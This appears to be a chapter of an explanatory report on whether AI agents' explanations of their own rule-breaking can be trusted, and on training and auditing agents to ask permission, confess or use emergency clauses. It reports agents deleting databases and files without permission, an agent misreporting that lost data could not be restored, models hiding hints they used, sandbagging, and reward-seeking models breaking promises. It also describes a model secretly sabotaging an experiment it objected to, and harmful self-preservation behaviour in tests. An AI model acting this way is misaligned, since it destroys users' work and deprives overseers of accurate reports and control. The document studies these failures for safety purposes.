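Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do, and they used an early, buggy version of the agents' software. But Ash's mistake is easy to repeat, because an agent knows which command it gave but may not know what the command did. A principal can therefore ask for a report based on a check made afterwards. "I deleted the 212 files on the list, and the folder was empty when I looked at 03:56" is much more useful than "I cleared the exports", if the agent really did look.

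### A confession after the damage

In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the customer database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had been working on a routine task. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent gave what he called a written confession. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) quotes part of it. The agent told Crane, "you never asked me to delete anything". It said it had acted on its own to "fix" a credential mismatch, and that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. It also listed the safety rules it had broken.

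Some of this is easy to confirm, because the session record should show what the agent deleted and whether anyone had asked it to. The agent's list of the rules it broke also shows that it could apply them correctly when asked. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same when Anthropic asked it who had authorised its attack.

The confession is much weaker evidence of why the agent deleted the database. The agent wrote it after the damage, with access to the session's record, in reply to someone who plainly thought it had done wrong. A different model, given the same record and told to answer as the culprit, could probably write an equally convincing confession, even though it had no part in the decision. If so, we can learn no more about the cause from the confession than a careful outsider could infer from the record.

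The remedy depends on why the agent broke the rule. If it lost track of the rule, the software should repeat it. If it considered the rule and overrode it, the problem is with the model. If it misunderstood how much the command would delete, PocketOS needed clearer tools. A fluent apology is consistent with all three causes, so it doesn't show which one applies.

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year's lecture notes. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude's apology: "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". Claude accepted blame, but Baude can't tell from the word "carelessness" whether the agent misread his request or the contents of the folder.

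### Hints that models use and do not mention

To test whether a model gives its real reason, researchers need to know the reason independently. In 2025 a team at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions, once as written and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch. The researchers then read the model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before answering, to see whether it mentioned the hint.

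The models usually did not acknowledge the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent, according to the summary in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). The models tended to write out an argument for the hinted answer as if they had reached it on their own.

Researchers have also caught a model doing this by examining its internal computations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a trigonometry problem that came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model's written working looked like an ordinary calculation, but internally it had started from the 4 and worked backwards to an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) notes that this kind of invention shows up in the diagram of the model's internal steps but not in the text the model writes.

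Newer models look better on this test, at least to a reader who can see everything they write. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 models with downloadable weights questions with misleading hints. In 10,506 cases, a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. These models write out their thinking before they write the answer meant for the user, and they left the hint out of both in only 11.8 per cent of these cases. But a reader who saw only the answers would have missed more than half of the cases in which a hint had influenced the model.

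A model's thinking can acknowledge a hint far more often than its answers do. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0 per cent of its thinking and in none of its answers, though this is a rough measure based on counting keywords. The gap also varies widely between models. In Young's results, the thinking and the answer diverged in 94.7 per cent of cases for Step-3.5-Flash but only 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B.

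The message that the disk agent's principal reads at 09:00 corresponds to the answer. If the agent behaves like most of these models, its real reason is more likely to appear in its thinking than in that message. The principal may never open the thinking, and many commercial products show only a summary of it.

The 2025 finding that models admitted a quarter of their hints can't be directly compared with the 2026 finding of nearly nine-tenths, because the models, the questions and the way of deciding what counts as an acknowledgement were all different. The way of deciding can change the result considerably on its own. In *Lie to Me*, one automatic method classed 69.7 per cent of the reasoning as faithful and another 82.6 per cent. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with someone, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points.

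*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a further experiment, in which a sentence inserted into the model's own thinking told it to leave an obvious item, such as Einstein, out of its answer. Some of the inserted reasons were mild, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others were outrageous, such as hatred of all humans. The inserted thoughts changed the models' answers, but the models did not disclose them. The failure to disclose mild reasons is more worrying for a principal, because a model would have had little reason to hide them.

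### How much a stated reason is worth

Suppose an agent breaks its instructions 100 times, 70 times to protect its principal and 30 times mainly to finish its task. It always says so when it was protecting its principal, but it admits to the other motive only 25 per cent of the time, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints.

On average, the principal will then read 92.5 explanations that give the good reason, and 70 of them will be true, or about 76 per cent. The principal could already have been 70 per cent sure before reading such an explanation, so it adds very little. The figure would rise to 82 per cent if the agent admitted the other motive half the time, and to 95 per cent if it did so 88 per cent of the time. These rates come from quiz questions and may be quite different for deletions, but the calculation shows why a good reason is informative only to the extent that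 the agent is willing to admit a bad one. Developers can train models to confess, which should help if the confessions are accurate.

### When the written reasoning does real work

A model's reasoning is not always for show. A person can add 7 and 5 without paper but needs it to multiply two six-digit numbers, and an error on the paper will end up in the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that found that language models' reasoning similarly tends to be faithful when they need it to do the task. It also cites a finding that models often keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

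*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts errors into a model's reasoning to test whether that reasoning steers the model. The reasoning was steering the model if it carries on from the error, and was decorative if the model reaches the same answer regardless. Which of these happens depends on how difficult the task is.

The disk agent did both kinds of work that night. Finding out which files were large, old and unopened took many steps, and the agent probably couldn't have done it without writing things down, so its written reasoning should be a fairly good guide to how it planned the deletion. Deciding that the rule didn't apply that night took no calculation, so the agent could have done it without writing anything down and come up with an argument later.

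### People explaining their choices

Humans are not very good at explaining their own behaviour either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments on this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the experimenters asked whether position could have influenced them, nearly all said no.

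Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices. Instead, people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, so an observer's guess is often just as good. The PocketOS confession may likewise be a plausible explanation rather than a report of what caused the agent's actions.

The comparison with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers is limited because they were explaining a quick judgement after making it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people who talk through a problem while solving it often do give some insight into their reasoning. A model's chain of thought is closer to thinking aloud, while an apology the next morning is closer to the shoppers' explanations, so a principal who has to choose between them should read what the agent wrote before it acted.

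### What a log can settle

People who favour acting first can reasonably reply that courts hear unreliable witnesses every day. Some witnesses misremember, some lie, and most tend to see their own conduct favourably. Judges and juries compare testimony with documents and other witnesses' accounts, and they often infer people's intentions from their actions. They could decide very few cases if they required witnesses to have perfect self-knowledge.

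An agent's account can be useful even if it is insincere, because the principal can check it. If the disk agent writes that it phoned the duty manager at 02:05 and again at 02:40, the principal can look at the phone records. The principal can just as easily compare the forecast and the list of files with the server's logs. With the report, the principal knows where to look and doesn't have to read a whole night's records. If a statement is found to be false, it also becomes evidence against the agent.

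This works only if the agent can't alter the log. Shapira and colleagues' agents could change any file in their workspace, including their memory and instructions. A record the agent keeps is another version of its own account, so the server or another system has to keep the log used to check it.

An agent's account of its motives is harder to check, because the questions may change the answer. Anthropic paused copies of the session in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems and asked the model whether its actions might do real harm. It acknowledged that they might 13 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the time if the question described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read. When it had conceded some chance of harm and the questioner asked why it was carrying on, it took back the concession in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing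 in only 7 per cent.

Anthropic now says its first account of the incidents should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Its earlier assessment of Mythos 5 also reported signs in the model's internal workings that the model is aware, while carrying out some of its reckless actions, that they are transgressive. Such evidence could one day contradict an agent that claims not to have known it was breaking a rule, but only a few specialists can collect it, and they do not treat it as conclusive.

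A principal, unlike a court, can test an explanation by rerunning the situation. *Position* (2026) describes the method, which is to change the factor that the model called decisive and see whether its behaviour changes as its explanation implies. For example, the disk agent might write that it deleted the exports only because the orders were about to be lost. The principal can give copies of the agent the same situation with twice as much disk space, so that the orders are no longer at risk. If the copies still delete the exports, the risk to the orders was not the reason, or not the only one.

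The test doesn't reveal what happened inside the agent on the original night, and a copy may behave differently if the test looks artificial. But it does show when the agent would repeat the deletion, which a principal who forgives it needs to know. An agent that acted to save the orders will do it less often than one that acted to finish its job.

### When there is nothing left to restore

Even a complete and truthful account may come too late to undo the damage. Agents can also be wrong about whether the damage can be undone. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives, although he had told it to make no more changes without permission. It admitted the deletion and said it had "panicked". It also said that rolling the database back to an earlier version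 would not work, but Lemkin tried it and it did.

A principal who believed an agent's false report that lost data could not be recovered might give up on the data, or keep using the system until the old version was overwritten. The agent may simply have been wrong about its own tools. But a wrong answer about recovery can do more harm than a wrong answer about motive, because it can make a temporary loss permanent. The principal should therefore check the backups directly or ask the people who run the backup system.

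PocketOS got its data back two days after the deletion. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered his files because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. The agent's apology played no part in the recovery, and if the agent had been able to delete the earlier versions too, Baude would have lost his files however frank the apology was.

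The figures from the disk example show how noticing and repairing depend on each other. A wrong deletion costs 30 if the files are gone for good and 5 if someone restores them from a backup. Let r be the chance that somebody reads the report, realises that the files mattered and restores them before the backup expires. Deleting the exports is then worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (5r + 30(1 − r)) = 2 + 5r.

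This comes to 7 if somebody always catches the mistake in time and 2 if nobody ever does, the same as with no backup. Backups kept for 30 days would not have helped a company that took as long to notice the deletion as Anthropic took to notice the homicide tip.

Some harms cannot be undone. If a detective had received the false tip and questioned an innocent person because of it, Anthropic could have explained in October exactly what its model had done, and the police could have corrected their files and apologised. But the person would still have spent the summer as a murder suspect.

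## How each disposition could be trained

Even a frank account can come too late, so it matters whether an agent breaks the rule at all. That depends largely on the dispositions it acquires in training. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to respond in one way across many situations, so an agent that phones its principal one night may not have a disposition to ask.

### Why task rewards favour acting

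Much of an agent's training uses *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that tests the model's code, or another model that reads the result.

Suppose an agent can finish a task only by doing something its instructions forbid without permission. Finishing earns a reward of 1. The principal would always give permission, but asking causes a delay that reduces the reward to 0.9. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the grader detects the deviation with probability d and subtracts a penalty k, so the average reward is 1 − dk. This is more than 0.9 whenever dk is below 0.1. For example, if the grader catches one deviation in 25 and subtracts 2, the average reward is 0.92, so training will favour breaking the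 rule even though the principal would have agreed.

A stricter grader fixes this. If d is 0.5 and k is 2, breaking the rule earns 0 on average. But suppose the developer, to avoid punishing good deviations, has a judge read the agent's explanations and excuse a fraction a of the detected deviations. The average penalty falls to 0.5 × 2 × (1 − a), and breaking the rule now earns a. The agent will break the rule whenever a exceeds 0.9.

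The judge may start out much stricter than that. But each time the agent is caught and avoids the penalty by explaining itself, training reinforces the kind of explanation that worked. The share of excused deviations can therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.95 even if the agent's reasons for deviating get no better. By then, persuasive explanations remove nearly all of the penalty, and the agent is using a decision rule meant only for the judge to guide its own conduct.

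The threshold is much lower when the principal is hard to reach. If the principal answers only one question in ten, and the agent earns nothing for a task it leaves undone, asking earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0. Breaking the rule also earns 0 when the judge excuses no deviations, so it earns more than asking if the judge excuses even a few.

Refusals cause a similar problem. If the principal refuses one request in five, asking earns only 0.7, because a refusal counts as a failure to finish. The developer can correct this by giving full reward to an agent that asks and then respects a refusal. Rewarding the agent for every question would be a mistake. With a bonus of 0.2, the agent would gain a net 0.1 from each question and learn to ask about things its principal had already allowed.

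### Training on when and what to ask

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, rewarded clarifying questions selectively. They had a language model remove necessary details from exam-style questions. For example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain became "a patient" with chest pain. Each exam question came with a list of the missing details. A larger model played the user, revealed only what the trained model asked for, and scored each turn against the list.

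| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers when it should still be asking | −2 |
| Asks a question that targets nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1 |
| Gives the right answer on the last turn | 1 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2 |

After training, a small model's accuracy on these incomplete questions rose from 33.2 to 61.5 per cent. It had obtained every missing detail before answering in 67.9 per cent of the cases it answered, up from 21.4 per cent. The penalty for aimless questions seems to have worked, since the model kept asking after it had every detail in only 3.0 per cent of cases, though that was up from 0.3 per cent.

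The model did worse when nothing was missing. On a separate set of tasks, it answered only 62.5 per cent of the clear ones without asking anything, compared with 100 per cent before training. Every published rate for clear tasks is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests there were only about eight of them, so this figure is rough. But the drop makes sense, because Zhao and colleagues built their training dialogues from questions with something missing or wrong, which gave the model little chance to learn that some questions need no clarification. A second model, trained to correct false claims in a question, asked redundant questions in 46.3 per cent of cases on the corresponding test.

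These models learned to ask for missing facts, but the disk agent may know every fact and still need permission. A developer could adapt the method by leaving permission, rather than a detail, out of the instructions. When asked, a simulated principal would sometimes agree, sometimes refuse and sometimes not reply. In half the tasks, the instructions would already permit the action, and asking for approval would lower the agent's score. Without those tasks, the agent could score well by asking every time.

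### Training on authority itself

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, trained models to check a user's permissions before doing anything else. The prompt includes labels for the user's permissions and for the permissions each document or tool requires. The model writes down which permission the request needs, which the user has, and whether they match. It then carries out the request or refuses.

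They did this by fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples instead of earning a score. The examples included requests with the right permission, the wrong permission, and no permission. A model trained this way can't succeed by refusing everything that looks sensitive, because the right response to the same request depends on who is making it.

The three trained models refused nearly all unauthorised requests. When the user had permission, the models handled between 94.5 and 96.1 per cent of phone tasks correctly, within one percentage point of models fine-tuned on the same tasks without the permission check. The gap was larger on a test of general knowledge, where one model scored 57.0 per cent, compared with 67.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning.

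The written check also appears to control what the model does. When Li, Liu and colleagues inserted a false mismatch into one model's check, its refusal rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent. The check therefore gives a principal better evidence of why the model refused than an apology would.

The models learned to refuse rather than ask, but a developer could replace the refusals in the training examples with requests for approval. A harder problem is that real instructions don't come with labels, so the disk agent has to work out for itself what its rule covers. The models were also small, with at most eight billion parameters.

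### Training on rules with their reasons

An agent that knows why a rule exists may apply it better in situations that its training examples didn't cover. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training models first on documents that discuss a set of principles, then on examples of the desired behaviour.

They first used a toy example about cheese to show that the reasons matter. One model read documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another read documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. They then trained both models on identical statements of cheese preference. The first model favoured cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

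They then wrote principles about self-preservation and used the same method on two larger models. In the test, a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other. Training only on examples that included written reasoning reduced the rate to 48 and 14 per cent.

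The most relevant result for emergency rules comes from a comparison of models trained on three documents with the same five rules. One document gave the rules alone, another added reasons, and the third added more detailed subrules. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted a safety policy to justify a harmful action. One model did this 20 per cent of the time with the rules alone, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with reasons. Giving the reasons made this model less likely to argue its way around the rules, though one might expect the opposite.

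It is less clear whether the effect survives further training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of a related method tended to disappear after a model was trained in reasoning. In realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, documents intended to make the model more aligned also produced about the same scores as documents intended to make it less aligned. OpenAI used a different set of documents, so its findings don't refute the earlier result, but a developer would need to repeat the comparison on a fully trained agent.

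Explaining the reasons for rules could also reduce needless asking. If the disk agent knows that the rule against deletion protects files that other departments use, it has less reason to wake someone about a temporary file it created ten minutes ago. Li, Wichers and colleagues measured harmful actions, not unnecessary questions, so this benefit remains a hypothesis. Knowing the reason could also lead the agent to decide, wrongly, that the exports are as unimportant as its temporary file. The document should therefore state that the agent should ask when an instruction clearly covers an action but the agent thinks the reason behind it doesn't apply.

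### Rewarding an honest report

Training an agent to explain itself afterwards requires a reward for the explanation, and the example with the lenient judge shows how that can go wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid the problem. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a *confession*, a separate report on how well the answer complied with instructions. In it, the model lists every explicit and implicit instruction, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.

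A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats on a test and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets a further reward for the admission.

The figures from the constructed example show why the separation matters. Suppose again that the grader catches half of all deviations and subtracts 2.

- If a confession counts against the agent, confessing makes detection certain, and the agent ends up with 1 − 2 = −1. An agent that keeps quiet earns 0 on average, so it learns to hide what it did.
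- If a confession earns forgiveness, breaking the rule and confessing earns 1, while asking earns 0.9. The agent learns to break the rule and admit it.
- If the confession has its own reward, the agent gains by telling the truth whatever it did. Asking still earns 0.9 for the task and breaking the rule still earns 0, so the confession gives it no new reason to deviate.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model disobeyed and failed to confess 4.4 per cent of the time. This seems to be a share of all cases, not of violations. If so, the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it disobeyed. That share would be about one in eleven if the model disobeyed in half of the cases, and almost half if it disobeyed in a tenth of them.

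Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about the model's honesty, but an agent won't report a deviation it doesn't recognise.

OpenAI also tested what happens when the grader is easy to fool. It had the model write letters whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and used a weak grader that was bad at counting to judge both the letters and the confessions. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of some other length, and the grader became worse at spotting violations. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

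Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* by comparing how hard each reward is to earn. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader, it gets more reward on average by cheating. Confessing is easier, because the model can simply point to how it cheated. Even if a false confession would succeed half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

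By the same reasoning, training stops rewarding honesty when a deviation is both hard to find and hard to explain. Suppose a grader notices an omission in one report in 100, but misunderstands an honest account of a subtle deviation and marks it wrong in one in 20. Training would then favour leaving the deviation out. Deleting 212 files is easy to explain, so the disk agent should be easier to train to report honestly than an agent that has slightly altered a forecast to make an emergency look more urgent.

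Results from an improved version of the training were mixed. When the model had misbehaved, it became more likely to admit that it had failed an objective as a result, rather than say it was unsure. When it had behaved well, training made little difference, because its reports were already mostly accurate. But results got worse on a test of *sandbagging*, which means performing badly on purpose. In this test, a model does so because it has read that a high score would prevent its release. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it did this to keep its score down. That motive may be what a principal most needs to know when deciding whether to accept an explanation.

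Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with monitoring a model's chain of thought. Confessions were often worse at revealing what had influenced an answer, such as a hint, but they can still work when a model writes out no reasoning. The researchers warn that a model may confess honestly to what its developers ask about and leave out problems the developers haven't thought of.

### When confession becomes a licence

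Barak and colleagues compare confession to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep the reward for its misbehaviour. The model loses nothing by confessing, but confession training also does nothing to discourage the misbehaviour. If the task grader catches only one deviation in 25, breaking the rule still earns 0.92, asking still earns 0.90, and an honest report adds the same amount to both. The agent therefore learns to break the rule and report it. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

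Some kinds of honesty training can make the behaviour itself worse. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) fine-tuned a model on dialogues in which it answers a factual question, sometimes falsely, and then truthfully reports whether it lied. The honesty carried over to a very different situation. When questioned about a hidden objective, the trained model revealed it almost every time, while the original model lied.

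Chaurasia, Tan and Li found a serious side effect of this method in 2026. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to confess to planted wrong answers got 48 per cent of factual questions wrong, although the original model could answer them correctly. The training had included the wrong answers as well as the confessions, so the model learned to produce both.

They then trained the model on its own mistakes instead of planted ones. This version's error rate on the same kind of question was only 11 per cent, close to the 9 per cent they report for the original model (though elsewhere they report essentially zero). But the honesty no longer transferred well. When instructed to defend a wrong answer and conceal the mistake, this version confessed only 5 percentage points more often when it was wrong than when it was right, compared with 48 points for the version trained on planted mistakes. Chaurasia and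 colleagues could not explain the difference, and they tested only one model, mostly with a single training run for each variant.

OpenAI's method doesn't have this flaw, because the confession reward applies only to the confession. Still, a developer who trains an agent to explain its deviations should compare how often it deviates before and after the training, because an agent that confesses to everything but deletes exports twice as often has not improved.

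### Models that follow the grader

Scoring explanations for honesty works only if the model learns to be honest rather than to say whatever its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning pushes models towards doing what the grader rewards. This is hard to observe directly because a grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so a model that follows the grader usually behaves the same way as one that follows the developer.

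They separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. For the other copy, they swapped the two styles. If each copy then used the style it believed the grader rewarded, the model was following the grader.

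Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the alternative was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices among those three alternatives changed comparatively little. The trend toward the grader was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others.

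Another test, this one of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then to choose between keeping its word and completing the task. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9 per cent of the time when it believed the reverse. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. In one example, the late version wrote "This is explicit deception" in its reasoning and went ahead.

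The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion did not create the habit. But when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it nearly always kept its promises, and a developer who tested it only with that belief would have missed the habit.

If the disk agent is like this late version, its explanation will contain whatever it expects the grader to reward. If the grader rewards convincing accounts of why the agent had to act, the agent will give them even on nights when it didn't have to. Rewarding honesty will probably produce more of it, but mainly about things the agent expects the grader to check. Developers should therefore score explanations against the server's logs and the agent's earlier reasoning, not on how sensible they sound. Even then, an agent that was honest to earn the reward may have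 less reason to be honest with a principal who isn't grading it.

This is also a problem for those who want agents to ask first. An agent that asks only because its grader rewards asking may stop when it thinks nobody is scoring it. But an agent that seeks approval can do particular damage when it explains its actions, because explanation is the only part of its behaviour meant entirely to win approval after the fact.

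These were unfinished versions of one model, and safety training may weaken the tendency. Højmark and colleagues doubt that ordinary methods will remove it, because a model that correctly guesses what its grader wants scores as well as one that shares its developers' aims. They also found that rewarding misconduct can strengthen it. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of another OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. A developer who rewards an agent for successful rule-breaking may therefore also strengthen its tendency to do what it thinks its grader wants.

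### Practising with emergency clauses

An agent that relies on standing permission has to read the clause that grants it, compare the clause with the facts and do only what it allows. This may be easier to teach than judging when to depart from a rule, because models already obey explicit rules almost perfectly in some tests. Li, Liu and colleagues varied the permissions attached to a request. Developers could adapt their method by varying the clause and the facts of an emergency.

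For the disk permission, each training case would change one fact:

| What changes | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and every condition holds | It may delete eligible files, and must report at once |
| The disk has 50 minutes left instead of 20 | Keep phoning |
| The duty manager answers | Do what the manager decides |
| Somebody opened one of the old files last week | Leave that file alone |
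| The agent used the permission on Monday and nobody has renewed it | Hold |
| The disk is full of video recordings instead of exports | Hold, and keep phoning |
| The principal has allowed the agent to delete old exports at any time | Delete without asking |

The last case discourages needless asking. The limits should also vary, so that the agent learns to read the clause instead of memorising "90 days". The setting should vary too, because an agent that has practised only on disks may not recognise the same structure in a clause about payments or a leaking pump. The developer should keep some kinds of emergency out of training and use them to test whether the skill carries over.

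Training should teach the agent that "may" permits an action without requiring it. If, whenever the conditions for deletion are met, the agent earns 1 for deleting and 0 for holding back, it will learn to delete every time. Some training cases should therefore include a good reason to hold back, such as the email about the auditors, and reward the agent for doing so.

Each clause should also come with its reasons, given how much they reduced the misuse of policies in the experiments by Li, Wichers and colleagues. But the agent should use the reasons only to narrow its permission. Suppose a clause excludes any file that a person or program has opened recently, and an automatic scan opened an old export last week. Even if the agent correctly concludes that no department is using the export, it should leave the file alone and suggest a better clause in the morning.

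The report can have its own reward, as in confession training, with a grader that checks the agent's list of deleted files against the server's. An agent that deleted a file outside the clause and reported it accurately would earn full marks for the report and none for the deletion.

### How each disposition could go wrong

Training rarely produces exactly the disposition a developer intended, so the likely errors matter too. An agent trained to ask may also ask about things nobody minds, as the model trained by Zhao and colleagues did with clear tasks. The principal will notice this quickly, because they receive each unnecessary question. The developer can then add more training cases in which asking lowers the score. The error still adds to approval fatigue, and the agent may also wait during an emergency when it already has permission to act.

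An agent trained to act and explain may start doing so even when nothing is urgent. Anthropic found similar behaviour when models objected to AI experiments they were supposed to help run. Several models interfered without permission but disclosed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced values the experiment depended on with zeros, let the run appear successful, and admitted this only when asked directly. Nothing indicates that training in explanation caused this, but it illustrates how an agent could continue acting on its own judgement after it stops reporting what it does. The principal would then receive fewer reports and could easily mistake that for an improvement.

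An agent trained to use standing permission is likely to err by seeing emergencies where there are none, or by treating a clause about exports as permission to delete anything old. It could also come to depend on clauses so much that it ignores harmless steps it may already take, such as pausing its own unnecessary job. The company can guard against the first two errors without relying on training, by having a program check the clause's conditions and block the deletion if any of them fails. A program can't do this for an agent whose only condition for acting is that it has a good reason.

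## How each disposition could be audited

A developer who has trained an agent to ask, to explain itself or to follow an emergency clause still needs to check whether the training worked. The easiest audit is to describe a situation, ask the agent what it would do, and compare its answer with what people think it should do. Pochampally built *DelegationBench* to test whether the resulting scores are reliable, and found three ways they mislead.

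### How a test of asking can mislead

*DelegationBench* has 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each gives a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios belong to 48 matched pairs that differ in a single feature: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, or whether other people would see the result. In one pair, a user wants generated files cleaned out of a downloads folder. The agent proposes to move a thumbnail to the Trash, where it stays for 30 days, in one version and to delete it permanently in the other. Each of ten models judged every scenario five times.

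A model can be scored by how often it agrees with the majority of the three computer-science students who labelled the scenarios. To test that score, Pochampally wrote a three-line keyword rule. It asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases suggesting a missing fact, asks for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule agreed with the students on 69.1 per cent of the scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

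Pochampally wrote the rule as a counterexample after seeing the scenarios, so it isn't evidence that keywords make a good policy. But a real model showed a similar weakness. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more often than any other model, yet its rate of acting did not change in any of the 12 pairs that made the consequences of a mistake worse.

The wording of the question also matters. When Pochampally presented 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent formats, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of acting shifted by as much as 52.5 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.8's shifted by only 4.2. An auditor who used only one format could have judged GPT-OSS-20B bold or cautious, depending on the format.

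The third problem is that models ask less often when they do the work themselves than when they judge a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell only from 19.2 to 15.8 per cent. The cause of the drop is unclear because, although the models could ask a question at any point, the tasks did not show them a proposed action or mention permission, and the response format also differed.

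This weakens a method that seemed easy and safe earlier, in which the agent records what it would do on its own and then asks anyway. The agent may record more careful choices than it would make if it were actually working alone at 02:00.

When a task ended in a question, Pochampally replied with a plain yes and let the model continue. After a simple request for permission, the model acted in 117 of 120 cases. It acted less often after a question about timing (33.3 per cent), a choice between alternatives (65.0 per cent) or a request that also sought information (75.0 per cent). A plain yes doesn't answer "Should I delete the files now or at 03:50?", so a model that stops there hasn't failed. An audit therefore needs a simulated principal who answers the question the agent asked.

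Models did much better when a written rule settled the matter. Pochampally tested three models on such cases. They scored between 97.3 and 100 per cent, with equal weight given to cases that called for action and cases that called for a question. All three also decided correctly at each of 17 points adapted from a retail service test. These results are encouraging for strict rules and standing permissions, but the cases were short and stated all the relevant facts.

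*DelegationBench* has other limits. The three students are a small, technically trained group, and they agreed only moderately on whether the agent should act. Of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility, 13 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Excluding those 13 pairs reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's response to higher stakes from 41.7 to 12.0 percentage points. The scenarios are invented, so they can't show how often such situations arise.

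### Recognising a risk and acting anyway

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap when an action is dangerous and not merely unauthorised. In one example, very close to the disk case, a user with a nearly full disk wants more space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. The study tested each model on 328 risky situations in three ways. Models recognised the risk more than 98 per cent of the time when the action was described in general terms, but only 60.3 to 88.4 per cent of the time when they read a record of an agent doing it. When the models had to carry on from just before the risky step themselves, they acted safely in only 4.8 to 25.6 per cent of cases.

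The last range is weak evidence about ordinary work, because Tang and colleagues built the test from cases where agents had already done something risky. The tested models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are also old now. The more useful finding is that the gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it was not clearly smaller in better models.

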